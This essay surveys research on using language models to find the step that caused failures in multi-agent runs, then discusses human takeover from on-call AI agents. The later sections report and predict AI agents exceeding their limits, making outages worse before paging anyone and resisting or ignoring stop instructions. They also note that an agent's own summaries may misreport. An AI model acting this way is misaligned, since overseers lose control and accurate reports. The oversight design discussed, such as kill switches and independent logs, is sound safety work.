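Reading a long log by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find the step that caused a failure. The usual target is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best-known test, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran part of this test on five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a specialised method that traces how errors spread and where agents get stuck in loops. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 much longer runs, averaging 156 steps, and tested several models on a sample of 200. The table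 shows how often each approach found the exact step.

| Failed runs | Recent models, asked directly | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, about 9 steps | 43–52% | 50% |
| Who&When, about 29 steps | 25–39% | 33% |
| LongRCA Bench, sample of 200 | 17% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Random guessing finds the step that caused the failure about 19 percent of the time in the shorter Who&When runs and 4 percent in the longer ones. Liao and colleagues' method used the older GPT-4o, so combining it with the newer models may well work better than either alone. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the longer runs are consistent with a sample of only 28, where a single run changes the score by 3.6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

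Identifying the responsible agent is easier, and the five recent models did so in 57 to 82 percent of Who&When runs. That is often enough to decide which agent's instructions to read first, but it narrows the search very little in the web shop, which has only two models.

People also disagree about which step is at fault. When two annotators independently read the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in 40 percent of cases, and in 38 percent their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before anyone scored the models. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another collection, in which all three annotators agreed on only 16 percent of the steps that any of them had marked as causing a failure. Some of the answers counted as model errors may therefore be defensible readings of the log.

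High scores on such tests can also mislead. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined tests with deliberately planted errors. In two sets of runs, a simple program found 95 to 100 percent of these errors by looking at the wording of each step in isolation. In one set, the agent's written reasoning always stopped at the planted error. Models trained on that set scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. In a different test, a word-based program found 66 percent of planted errors but only 20 percent of natural ones. It therefore helps to ask for a diagnostic tool's results on natural failures before choosing it.

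The most effective way to improve an investigation is to test suspected causes by re-running the workflow. Ma and colleagues had a model list suspicious steps in failed low-code workflows. Choosing from the list by reading alone identified the faulty step in 46.3 percent of cases. Replacing each suspicious step's output with a corrected one and re-running the workflow raised this to 65.8 percent. Knowing where a failure began doesn't explain why it happened. Even when given the correct step and a list of possible causes, the model named the right cause only 45.6 percent of the time.

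A poor diagnosis leads to poor repairs. When Ma and colleagues had agents repair the workflows without knowing the location or cause of the failures, the agents fixed 16 percent of them and broke 14 percent of the cases that had worked. When the agents knew both, they fixed 67 percent and broke 3 percent.

This target suits loops poorly, as does a taxonomy that assigns each failure to one stage. In the shop's restart loop, the rule would identify the first change as the cause, but the actual fault is the missing wait after a restart, which isn't a step in the log. Automatic attribution is therefore more useful for deciding where an investigator should start reading than for deciding what to fix.

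### When a person has to take over

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, the software developer Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should be the first to respond when live software breaks. Tane points out that teams set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers. An agent can investigate far more alerts, including weak signals that people ignore, and when it finds something new, it can page a person with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a product based on this idea, but the proposal is plausible. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes using Claude as the first responder when the company's automated software tests fail. One night, about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning.

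Tane suggests starting with the noisiest alert. For two weeks, the agent gets read-only access and posts its diagnosis before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often the engineers conclude something the agent hadn't. This is safe but a weak test, because engineers who have just read a confident diagnosis may stop looking, and the count leaves out the agent's false claims. If the alert fires 40 times and the agent misses nothing, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A noisy alert is also unlikely to involve the rare, complicated incident that matters most.

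Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, worries about that kind of incident. In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (August 2026), he accepts that agents will resolve many problems, but he expects that one day they will try to fix something they can't handle and make it worse before they page anyone. Engineers who join then will have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may also have to fight agents that are still trying to help. He adds that people can usually predict how a colleague will behave, whereas agents in a recent real security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face pursued their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would.

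Hochstein is making a prediction, and he gives no example of an outage that unfolded this way. He also assumes that agents can act without approval, while much of Tane's proposal has the agent write a fix that an engineer accepts or rejects. But Tane's plan allows some automatic fixes, and the shop's agent already works without a person. The argument depends on letting the agent decide when to ask for help, which is easy to get wrong because an agent that has misread the situation is also likely to misjudge whether it is coping.

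The shop can remove that step by setting the harness to page an engineer after two changes have failed to reduce the load time, regardless of the agent's assessment. If 5 percent of its 2,000 alerts a year reach that point, engineers would get about two pages a week. Some would be unnecessary, but an engineer would have much less to investigate after two changes than after twenty.

An alert about a failure should not depend on the system that failed. In one of Wu's incidents, the program that delivers messages was down for nine hours and three safeguards failed: a quiet-hours filter silenced both alert channels, a monitor logged a warning without sending it, and a restart script reported success without checking. Alerts about that program now travel by a separate route.

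Once the engineer arrives, they need a switch that withdraws the agent's credentials, cancels any pending changes and keeps the agent paused when the next alert fires. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because it may not obey an instruction in its context. The record of the agent's actions should come from the deployment tool and include the metrics before and after each change, because the agent's own summary may repeat the misreading that caused the incident.

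Engineers who rarely take over will be slow at it, so the shop should rehearse on its test copy and time how long they take to pause the agent. The limit of three changes an hour was based on their taking 40 minutes. If they take two hours in the rehearsal, the same limit allows six changes and 36 minutes of slow pages. The shop should then lower the limit or find a faster way to reach someone.
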